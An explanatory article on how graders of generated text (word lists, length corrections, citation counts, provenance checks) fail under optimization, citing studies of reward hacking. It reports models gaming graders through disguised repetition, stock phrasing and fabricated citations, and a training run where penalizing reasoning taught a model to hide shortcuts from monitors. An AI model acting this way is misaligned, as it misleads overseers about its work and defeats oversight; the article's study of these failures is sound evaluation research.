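# Surface-feature checks and provenance checks in grading generated text

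## What the two kinds of check test, and why optimization matters

Language models write more reports, summaries and answers than people have time to grade, so developers score many of them automatically. A *grader* is any procedure that scores generated text. It may be a short script that counts words, a small trained model, or an *LLM judge*, which is a large language model with grading instructions in its prompt. Developers use the scores to rank systems, choose one answer from several, and train the models that write the text.

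A grader can check text that cites sources in two ways. A *surface-feature check* uses only the text itself, such as its length, its formatting, whether it contains banned words, or how many citations it has. A *provenance check* tests whether a claim is linked to its cited source as it should be, so a person or program has to find and read the source. Most surface-feature checks take very little computation, while a provenance check usually requires a download and a call to another model for every claim.

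Either kind of check can look accurate on ordinary text and then fail once an optimizer is applied. An *optimizer* is any process that changes text, or a model, to raise the grader's score.

### The score as a stand-in

A reader of a sourced answer wants something like accurate claims with sources that support them. No grader measures that directly. Researchers call the grader's score a proxy reward and what the reader wants the true reward. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe the true reward as the one "we would be happy to optimize". *Reward hacking* means raising the score while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. Biddulph and Carroll define it more narrowly, requiring the true reward to fall, but a score that rises while quality stays the same also misleads anyone who relies on it.

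Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) has a compact version for language models. A policy π is a model viewed as a rule for producing answers. Let S(π) be the average score the grader gives those answers and T(π) their average true quality. The grader is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with S(π) < S(π′) and T(π) > T(π′), so that moving from π to π′ raises the score but lowers the quality.

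This condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. A grader that gives every answer the same mark would be unhackable but useless. Over a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. In principle, then, an optimizer can nearly always hack a grader, so a builder needs to know whether the optimizer at hand will reach the policies where score and quality diverge, and how soon.

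### Three optimizers

The simplest optimizer, *best-of-n* sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers to the same question, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the true reward is whether the final answer is right. They used a small Llama model to write the answers and a trained reward model to grade them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by n = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, with the same grader, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that the grader is roughly right about typical answers. A larger n brings in more atypical ones, and best-of-n picks those that the grader badly overrates.

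Quality need not follow that curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways quality can change as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or decline from the start. The four cannot be distinguished by the grader's score, because the best score never goes down as samples are added.

*Repeated rewriting* is the second optimizer. A model repeatedly edits the text in response to the grader's feedback and resubmits it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both edit and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores climbed and stayed high, while human ratings of the same essays fell in the last round. Scores from a second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, stayed close to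 the human ratings. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) repeated the exercise with a newer model and 984 computational linguistics papers. After ten rounds of edits that the prompt restricted to cosmetic changes, the LLM reviewer's score had risen for 36% of papers and fallen for 22%. When the reviewer scored the unedited papers again as a control, 27% went up and 28% went down, so the edits produced a real but small shift. It is unclear how much of that shift is hacking, since no human reviewers read the edited versions and some of the edits may have made the papers clearer.

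The same loop can revise a model's prompt instead of its text. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, a model had to solve a word puzzle and then list every possible flaw in its solution, and an LLM grader read the whole response. A program that rewrote the prompt to raise the score tended to find prompts that suppressed the self-criticism.

The third optimizer, *reinforcement learning*, changes the model itself. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works in four steps:

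1. Sample a group of answers to one question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*).
2. Score each answer with the grader.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far the model may move.

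An older method, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to predict what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average for that.

Only score differences within the group affect the advantage. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The best one gets an advantage of about 1.41. If four equally good answers instead score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, because one earned an extra hundredth of a point for tidy formatting, that answer's advantage is about 1.73. A surface bonus that is tiny on the full scale can therefore steer training whenever the answers otherwise score the same. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the advantage applies to the whole answer. An empty sentence in a high-scoring answer is therefore reinforced as much as the good sentences around it.

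*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking during training with GRPO. When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The company used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training.

### What each check tests

*DeepSeek-R1* also contains two reasonable surface-feature checks. One rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags. The other measured the share of words in that reasoning that belonged to the target language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese. The language reward worked, but it slightly lowered the model's performance on a coding benchmark. Both checks made sense because the surface feature was what DeepSeek wanted. Problems arise when a surface feature stands in for something else, as when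 a grader treats the number of citations as a sign of how well supported an answer is.

Provenance checks test whether the source exists, whether it is on the topic of the claim, and whether it supports the claim. Each of these is harder to check than the one before. The strict form of the last test requires *entailment*, meaning that if the source is true, the claim must be true.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked roughly these questions about research reports by 14 models. Their software split each report into claim-citation pairs (one statement with one cited source), fetched the source, and tested whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts. For the frontier models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of pairs passed the factual test. GPT-5 Mini had 99.3%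 working links and 38.9% supported facts. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make 150 tool calls instead of 2, its factual score dropped from 79% to 17%, while its link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. Those models have since had successors, and the exact scores will date. The gap between the scores is more useful, because it shows that a grader that checks only links and relevance can report excellent results for a text whose citations mostly fail the factual test.

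An invented example shows where each check stops. A user asks what changed in the town of Wexcombe after it installed LED street lamps, and a model answers in four sentences:

- **A.** Wexcombe replaced 4,200 street lamps with LEDs in 2019 (Wexcombe Town Council, *Annual Report 2020*).
- **B.** The new lamps cut the town's lighting bill by 60% (Harding 2021, *Street Lighting Costs in Wexcombe*).
- **C.** Night-time road accidents fell by a third within two years (Pell and Strand 2022, *Collisions After Relighting*).
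- **D.** The new lamps have therefore brought changes to the town.

Sentence A is true, and the council's report supports it. Harding's study is real within the example, but it puts the saving at 35%. Pell and Strand never wrote anything of the kind. Sentence D cites nothing and restates the user's question as an answer.

| Sentence | No banned words, acceptable length | Has a well-formed citation | Source exists | Source is on topic | Source supports the claim |
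|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| C | pass | pass | fail | nothing to read | nothing to read |
| D | pass | fail | no citation | no citation | no citation |

The two surface-feature columns cannot separate A from B or C. Passing those checks shows only that the text has a certain form, which an optimizer can produce without the substance. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, applies this to invented references, arguing that a fabricated citation looks exactly as good as a real one to an evaluator who never checks. Naboulsi's answer to whether such evaluators cause models to fabricate citations is "possibly, but not proven".

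An *existence check* catches C and lets B through, but it needs a rule for near misses. Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, and a real title listed under another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Testing the link is a cruder substitute. Onweller and colleagues' link test fails a genuine article behind a paywall and passes any address that returns accessible content.

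Sentence B also passes the topic question, and some graders deliberately let it through at this stage. The first prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has the grader check only whether a core claim has a citation, whether the cited document is among those the system retrieved, and whether it is about the same subject as the claim. Later steps check for overstated claims. This order is sensible as long as nobody takes a pass at the first step to mean that the claim is supported.

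Only the support question catches B. A claim passes if the source contains it, but the source could be wrong, as the council may have miscounted its lamps. Rejecting C shows only that this citation gives no reason to believe the claim, and accidents in Wexcombe may still have fallen by a third. Onweller and colleagues' factual test gives zero both to claims that the source contradicts and to claims that it never mentions.

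Sentence D is awkward for a different reason. A provenance check works on claim-citation pairs, and D has no citation, so the grader's designer has to decide whether uncited sentences count against the answer or are left out of the score. Onweller and colleagues' software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. If the model moved D (minus its "therefore") to the top of the answer, the software would assign it the council's report, which would probably count as support because D claims so little. D would then pass every column of the table while telling the reader nothing. Pham and colleagues call a sentence *vacuous* when a support checker accepts it based on the question alone.

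### Measuring a check's errors

Every check rejects some good items and accepts some bad ones. For example, a support check might accept 760 of 800 good claim-citation pairs and 50 of 200 bad ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False pass rate | share of bad items that the check accepts | 50 of 200, or 25% |
| False rejection rate | share of good items that the check rejects | 40 of 800, or 5% |
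| Precision | share of accepted items that are good | 760 of 810, or 94% |
| Recall | share of good items that the check accepts | 760 of 800, or 95% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% |
| AUROC | chance that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one (50% is guessing) | needs graded scores |

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which class is the target. The table treats good pairs as the target. If bad pairs are the target instead, the same check has a precision of 79% (150 of the 190 it rejects), a recall of 75% and an F1 of 77%. A published F1 therefore means little unless the reader knows which class was the target. *Macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for both classes, is about 86% here. Biddulph and Carroll treat bad cases as the target when they report recall, which is the share of actual reward-hacking cases that a monitor caught.

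A check's precision also depends on the share of bad items. If half of the pairs were bad instead of a fifth, the same check's precision on good pairs would fall from 94% to 79%, even if both its error rates stayed the same.

Optimization makes false passes more likely because it selects for the check's mistakes. Suppose a system drafts 16 versions of a bad claim and keeps any that pass a check with the 25% false pass rate above. If the check's mistakes are independent across versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%. Cutting the false pass rate to 5% still leaves a 56% chance. Real mistakes are seldom independent, since a checker that rejects one wording of a claim will often reject the next, so best-of-n sampling gets a bad claim through less often than these figures suggest. This correlation protects less against reinforcement learning, which can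 find one type of mistake and then exploit it in every answer.

So a false pass rate measured on ordinary text is best read as a starting value. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to track how it changes. One model grades the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies later regrades them against the same criteria. The panel's verdict requires all three to agree. If the training score rises and the panel's does not, the model has been learning to exploit its grader's mistakes. The panel members also make mistakes, with a macro-F1 of 79% to 81% against human graders in medicine and science, so errors they share with the training grader stay hidden.

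## Using word lists, length corrections and style rules

The simplest surface-feature check is a list of words and phrases that the text may not contain. A builder can write the list by hand, but it is more systematic to compare a model's writing with human writing and ban whatever the model overuses. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) automated this method for fiction. They use "slop" to mean phrasing that models repeat so often that readers recognize it as machine-written.

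### Building a ban list

For each word or phrase p, the *over-representation ratio* compares how often a model uses it with how often people do:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

Here f_LLM(p) is the frequency of p in the model's text, and f_human(p) is its frequency in a human corpus. A word that turns up 30 times per million words in a model's stories and 0.5 times per million in human text has a ratio of 60. Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts on Reddit, calculated ratios for single words and two- and three-word sequences, and listed the highest. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. That sequence looks ungrammatical because the software drops common function words, such as "against" and "her", before it counts. A grader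 that uses the list has to drop the same words from the text it checks, or it will miss the phrase.

A word's overuse ratio depends heavily on the human corpus used for comparison. Paech and colleagues compared phrases with amateur fiction from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, but compared single words with a general word-frequency database. They found "stammered" at 2,043 times the human rate, probably partly because the word is more common in stories than in news articles. A ban list for research reports would need human research reports as its baseline. It would also need a minimum count, because a word that people almost never write can reach a very high ratio after a few uses.

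A word list also fits the model it came from better than it fits any other model. Paech and colleagues found that overused phrases are similar within a model family but differ between families. A grader that ranks several systems with a list drawn from one of them will tend to penalize that system most.

Entries on the list can be single words, fixed sequences of words (*n-grams*) or *regular expressions*, which describe a pattern with gaps in it. Regular expressions can catch sentence shapes such as "It's not X, it's Y", which some models use 6.3 times as often as people do. A rough pattern for a related shape is

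`\bnot\b[^.!?]{1,60}\bbut\b`

which matches the word "not", then up to 60 characters without the end of a sentence, then "but". It would flag "The saving was not 60% but 35%", which is exactly the correction that sentence B about Wexcombe needs. It would miss "The saving wasn't 60%. It was 35%." Tightening the pattern reduces the first kind of mistake and adds to the second.

### What Antislop does with the list

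A grader can count the matches and subtract points for each one. Antislop instead stops the model from producing them as it writes.

One crude way to ban phrases is to forbid the first *token* of each one. Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning it this way also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". Banning 8,000 patterns this way lowered Gemma's writing score from 68 to 28 out of 100. Paech and colleagues' *sampler* acts only after a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then returns to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of the first token and draws again.

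The sampler multiplies that probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At s = 0.2, the probability drops by a factor of 100. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the word starts with a probability of 0.99. Its probability drops to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times that of the next candidate, so the sampler allows it. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories and still allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

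All this going back and redrawing is slow. Output speed fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained models to avoid the patterns without the sampler. They compared their own training method, FTPO, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of preferred and rejected text. GPT-5 graded the general quality of the writing and Claude Sonnet 4 graded long stories. The results for Gemma with 8,000 banned patterns were:

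| Model | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| After FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| After DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

Paech and colleagues rightly present this as a success for FTPO. But a grader that scored only the ban list would give the two trained models almost the same mark, although the DPO model writes far worse. It would also report a huge improvement from the untrained model to the FTPO model, although GPT-5's quality score did not change. The DPO model fits the definition of reward hacking if GPT-5's score is a measure of true quality. That is a fair assumption for a drop this large, though LLM judges have biases and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the measurement.

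The removal figures cover only the patterns on the list. In one example from *Antislop*, the model learns to replace "Elara" with names such as Nadia, Freya or Isolde, any of which could become the next overused name. The FTPO model kept 95% of its original vocabulary diversity, so it was not relying on a few substitutes. Paech and colleagues also cite a 2023 benchmark by Jon and colleagues in which models replaced banned words with slightly respelled versions or related forms of the same word.

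### Correcting for length and formatting

A grader can score length directly, for example with a word limit. A *length correction* instead takes another grader's verdicts and tries to remove the effect of length from them.

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. Dubois and colleagues added a length correction to it in 2024. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each question, they fit this logistic regression:

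log-odds(M beats baseline) = θ + φ · tanh(d / σ)

M is the system being tested, d is the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function keeps the length term between −1 and 1, so a few very long answers cannot dominate the fit. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps, and θ measures M's advantage after accounting for length. The *length-controlled win rate* is the win rate the regression predicts when d is zero.

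Suppose M answers 1,000 questions. Its answer is as long as the baseline's on 200 of them and longer by a fixed amount on the other 800.

| M's answer | Questions | Wins | Win rate | Log-odds | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 200 | 90 | 45% | −0.20 | 0 |
| Longer | 800 | 480 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| All | 1,000 | 570 | 57% | | |

The first row gives θ = −0.20. The second gives φ = (0.41 + 0.20) / 0.99, or about 0.61. Setting the length term to zero everywhere leaves only θ, which corresponds to a win rate of 45%. M's uncorrected win rate against the baseline was 57%, so the correction moves M from ahead of the baseline to behind it.

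Whether 45% is the fairer number depends on why the longer answers won. If the judge favors answers just for being longer, the correction is right. If M wrote more on the questions it could answer best, or if the extra text contained things the user needed, the correction wrongly lowers M's score. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it uses only lengths and verdicts. It would also be less reliable if M padded every answer by the same amount, because there would be no first row and we couldn't tell from M's own results how much the padding had helped.

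Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two anonymous answers, extends the method to several features at once:

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄

The leaderboard ranks systems by their β values. The four style terms cover length, headers, bold text and lists. Each starts as the difference between the two answers' values for that feature, divided by their sum, so answers of 600 and 400 tokens give a length term of 0.2 before rescaling. All systems share the same γ coefficients, so the regression can estimate the effect of length from other systems' answers even if one system always writes long ones. But it adjusts only for the features it includes. A confident tone or an impressive vocabulary has no term of its own, so its effect stays in β.

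### Judges differ in how they treat length

No single length correction suits every judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand each of 50 answers to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. Five LLM judges compared the short and long versions. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Soumik calculated a similar score for pairs with the same content in markdown (headers, bold text and bullet points) and in plain prose.

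| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's slight preference for short answers could be chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is too wide to be explained by chance. A fixed length penalty that corrected Llama's length bias would make Claude clearly favor short answers.

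Soumik also ran a control with 25 complete answers, each paired with a version cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that reward padding can recognize when a longer answer contains more.

Most judges seem to prefer markdown much more than people do. Two human annotators who saw 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are a very small sample, but the gap is wide.

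Better prompts help somewhat. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. None of the prompting methods reduced the length preference in all the judges. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a builder with a newer judge would have to repeat the measurements, which is easy because a model can write the padded and reformatted versions.

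### The case for surface checks

Despite these faults, surface-feature checks have advantages over a model-based grader. They take so little compute that a developer can apply them to every sample in a long training run. They also give the same text the same mark every time, unlike the LLM reviewer in Hatzel and colleagues' control test, whose scores shifted so that an optimizer using them would be fitting a lot of noise.

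These checks are also easy to audit. A writer who loses points for a banned phrase can find the phrase and dispute the penalty. Antislop's lists are plain text, and Paech and colleagues recommend that a person review them before production use, partly because an automatic list could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles. An LLM judge's score is harder to audit because the judge may not explain it, and any explanation it gives may not be the real reason for the score.

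Surface checks also catch crude failures well. A program can detect a text that has fallen into a loop by calculating the share of five-word sequences that appeared earlier in the text. The share is close to zero in most prose and close to one in a loop. Some subtler habits are easier to count than to judge. Paech and colleagues note that standard quality metrics rarely penalize the "not X, but Y" construction, while their regular expressions found every instance and reduced its rate in a small Qwen model to zero.

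The case for a surface check is strongest when the surface feature is itself the goal. If a newspaper wants summaries of at most 80 words, a word count measures that requirement perfectly, and an optimizer that satisfies the count also meets the requirement. DeepSeek's reward for keeping the reasoning in one language was a check of this kind. A list of banned phrases comes close to this, but a reader who is tired of "voice barely above a whisper" is probably tired of stale phrasing in general, and the list contains only some examples of it.

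### Training against length and repetition rules

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used such checks as training rewards in *LongWriter-Zero*. They combined three rewards and used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write texts thousands of words long.

1. The *length reward* uses a second model's estimate of a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer within the range scores 1. A shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit, and a longer one loses points steadily as it approaches a maximum.
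2. The *format reward* checks that the answer has one section of reasoning followed by one section of final text. It also penalizes repetition.
3. The *writing reward* comes from a model that Wu and colleagues trained on human choices between pairs of texts. It is meant to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness.

They included the repetition penalty because they expected the length score to encourage repetition. An 1,800-word draft of the 3,000-word essay has a length score of 0.67, and adding any 900 words raises it to 1. The easiest way to add them is to repeat text already in the draft.

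Wu and colleagues rescaled each reward within its group of answers before averaging, to stop any one reward from outweighing the others. This corrects for unequal scales, but, as in the earlier tidy-formatting example, tiny differences in length can then count as much as a large difference in writing quality.

The trained model reached a rating of 1447 on Wu and colleagues' own writing benchmark, compared with 1343 for DeepSeek-R1, and human annotators also tended to prefer its texts. But it had three faults. It sometimes repeated passages with slight changes in wording, which met the length target and avoided the penalties on repeated sentences and n-grams. It used formulaic openings, such as "Early morning...", that reliably scored well. It also inserted sophisticated terms where they added no meaning, because the writing reward had a mild bias toward them. Wu and colleagues do not report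 how often each fault occurred.

Only the disguised repetition got past a written rule. The openings and keywords exploited the writing reward, a trained model meant to judge overall quality. It had evidently learned that certain words tend to appear in texts people prefer. A learned grader can therefore contain surface-feature checks that nobody put there, and these are harder to find than entries on a ban list. LLM judges can have them too. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found that edits to style alone raised several LLM judges' scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale and got past standard style control.

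Wu and colleagues responded with stricter structural checks and a multi-stage repetition detector, which greatly reduced the most common hacks but did not eliminate them. This is not surprising, because loosening a detector's matching criteria to catch more near-copies eventually penalizes essays for returning to their own subject.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

In *LongWriter-Zero*, the optimizer added surface features that scored well. Optimizers can also remove features that score badly, which is more worrying when those features were useful evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

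Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, open talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the characteristics of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

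Searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, even though the behavior had become more common and harder to spot. In a similar Google run after the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. One small run cannot show how strong the effect would be in a large one. Google cites the case as one reason it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

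Besides making the score misleading, the penalty made the model's words worse evidence of what it was doing. They had been decent evidence before, because nothing rewarded the model for hiding a shortcut. Once the words affected the reward, a monitor that relied on them lost much of its value.

### Why surface scores come apart from quality

These failures happen because an optimizer can change a surface feature without changing the content. Almost any claim can be worded in thousands of ways, some longer, some with more headers, some with none of the banned phrases. If the score depends on the wording, the optimizer can find the highest-scoring version without making the claim any more accurate.

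People who know a subject well use its vocabulary and usually have more to say about it, so a grader that rewards technical terms or length will look accurate when tested on human essays. In those essays, the writer's knowledge produces both the surface features and the quality. An optimizer can add the terms or length directly, which is nearly always easier than acquiring the knowledge. A high correlation between a surface feature and quality in existing text is therefore weak evidence of how the feature will behave as a reward.

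For example, a model can shorten Sentence B, add a bold heading, replace every overused word and state the 60% saving in a more scholarly tone. Each change may raise a surface score, and so would a second citation if the grader counts citations. The 60% figure would still contradict Harding's study.

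## Why counting citations without opening them fails

A grader that counts citations without opening the sources is running a surface-feature check.

The four sentences about Wexcombe contain three citations, and only the council's report supports the claim it is cited for. At one point per citation, the answer scores three. If an editor corrects the lighting saving to 35% and deletes the claim about road accidents, the answer becomes much better, but its score falls to two. If the editor instead backs the accident claim with another invented study, the score rises to four.

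Like length, the number of citations is a better guide to quality in human writing than in generated text, because a person who cites a study has usually had to find it. A language model can write a reference in a few dozen tokens whether or not the work exists.

How much this matters depends on what people and LLM judges reward when they compare answers, because developers train graders on those comparisons. It also depends on what models do when asked for more citations.

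### Crowd votes and irrelevant citations

For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems with web search. Visitors to a public website typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous systems side by side and voted for the better one. Voters could click the citations to open the sources.

The researchers then fit the same kind of regression that Chatbot Arena uses for style. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209), as did longer answers (0.334). The link with citations was strongest for analysis questions and not significant for how-to questions.

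A preference for more citations could be sensible if the extra citations supported the answer. To test this, Miroyan and colleagues downloaded more than 20,000 pages cited in about 780 conversations. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each claim-citation pair by whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it, then included the number of pairs of each type in the regression.

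Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the regression's rescaled measure, one more unit of either type raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, possibly because voters ignored them or because there were too few to tell.

These are correlations, and longer answers tend to contain more citations of every type. Miroyan and colleagues do not report a control for length in this regression, so both coefficients may partly reflect voters' preference for long answers. That would weaken the claim that citations themselves win votes, but it would not explain why supporting citations did hardly any better than irrelevant ones.

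Labeling mistakes might explain some of that, because a labeler that often confuses the two types makes their coefficients more similar. The researchers also found that some of the "irrelevant" pairs were near misses, with loosely related sources or claims that differed subtly from the page. A voter could have noticed these problems only by reading the page.

A reward model trained on these votes would probably learn to reward an irrelevant citation about as much as a supporting one. The votes also affect rankings. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, citation count and type of source, the systems' scores moved closer together, so these features may explain some of the gap between systems. However, answers with more citations can also be more accurate.

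### What researchers and LLM judges prefer

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers with access to the cited papers chose between two answers to a scientific question. Four LLM judges compared the same answers without access to the papers.

Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their *diversity*, which they measured as

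D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each of them twice doubles the count but leaves the diversity at 2. If five of those eight citations go to one paper and the other three papers get one each, the diversity drops to about 1.5.

The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

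| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 |

The researchers preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations. ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level training, shows the same pattern with larger effects (+11.7 points for source diversity and −6.5 for citation count).

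Several things could explain why the crowd and the researchers seem to disagree about the number of citations:

- **The voters.** The researchers were judging scientific answers, often in fields they knew, while the crowd asked about anything from market trends to cartoon characters.
- **Access to the sources.** Both groups could open them, so access alone can't explain the difference. Researchers may be more likely to use it, but neither study reports how often people clicked.
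- **The controls.** Hou and colleagues held length and the amount of unique content constant. If the crowd liked long answers and long answers had more citations, the crowd's preference for citations would look larger than it was.
- **The measure.** Miroyan and colleagues describe their count as the number of cited sources, which overlaps with diversity. Hou and colleagues' count, with diversity held constant, mostly captures citing the same sources again. A reader could like extra sources and dislike repeated citations, in which case the two results would not conflict at all.

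I would put most weight on the last two. Showing readers the same answer with different numbers of citations would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment.

The LLM judges' preference for diverse sources was roughly three to four times as strong as the researchers', although the judges could see only the sources' names. SciArena's answers drew on papers that a search system had retrieved, so diversity there usually meant real variety. Rewarding diversity would be as easy to exploit as rewarding a plain citation count, because a model could get the highest possible diversity by inventing a new reference for every sentence.

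The judges also scored citation count differently. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically to compare answers, strongly favored answers with fewer citations, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. A developer who swaps one judge for another may therefore change how citation count affects the grade without noticing.

In another test, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer. Wrong years, future years and scrambled titles made the judges less likely to choose that answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles lowered their preference for it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. Swapped addresses arguably do the most harm to a reader who wants to check a claim, but they are the hardest to notice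 without opening a link.

A count also ignores which sentences have the citations. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences over every other category and chose sentences with numbers 62% of the time. The best of eleven language models agreed with them on 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A grader that only counts citations gives one for a drug dose the same credit as one for something every reader knows.

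### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi measured how often models invent sources when a user asks for them. He pre-registered the study, publishing his predictions and planned analyses before querying any model.

The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of them called for a well-known work and a third for a real but rarely cited one. The rest called for a work that does not exist, so any citation in reply to them had to be wrong. Each model answered every question under four prompts:

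1. The question alone.
2. The question and a request for at least two academic citations.
3. The question and a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation.
4. The question and a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, with no mention of citations.

The study used twelve *checkpoints*, or saved versions of a model at different stages of training, from three open model families. Each family had a *base* model, which has learned only to continue text, and three *post-trained* versions, which have also learned to answer requests. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation, and as clean if it had no citations.

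Asking the post-trained models for citations raised their fabrication rate from 34% to 74%. Without a correction to the way Naboulsi verified citations, the rise was from 32% to 57%. The same request lowered the three base models' rate from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything.

A request for citations might raise fabrication by making the model write more, since a longer answer has more room for citations. The fourth prompt, which tests this, produced a fabrication rate of 45% in the post-trained models, compared with 34% for the question alone. That was still 28 percentage points below the rate for the citation request, though the gap was 13 points without the correction. Length therefore explains some of the increase, but most of it comes from the request for citations.

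A prompt permitting uncertainty had the opposite effect, cutting the rate from about 33% to 11% across base and post-trained models combined. A grader that rewards citation count works against such a prompt, because a response that states it has no source scores zero.
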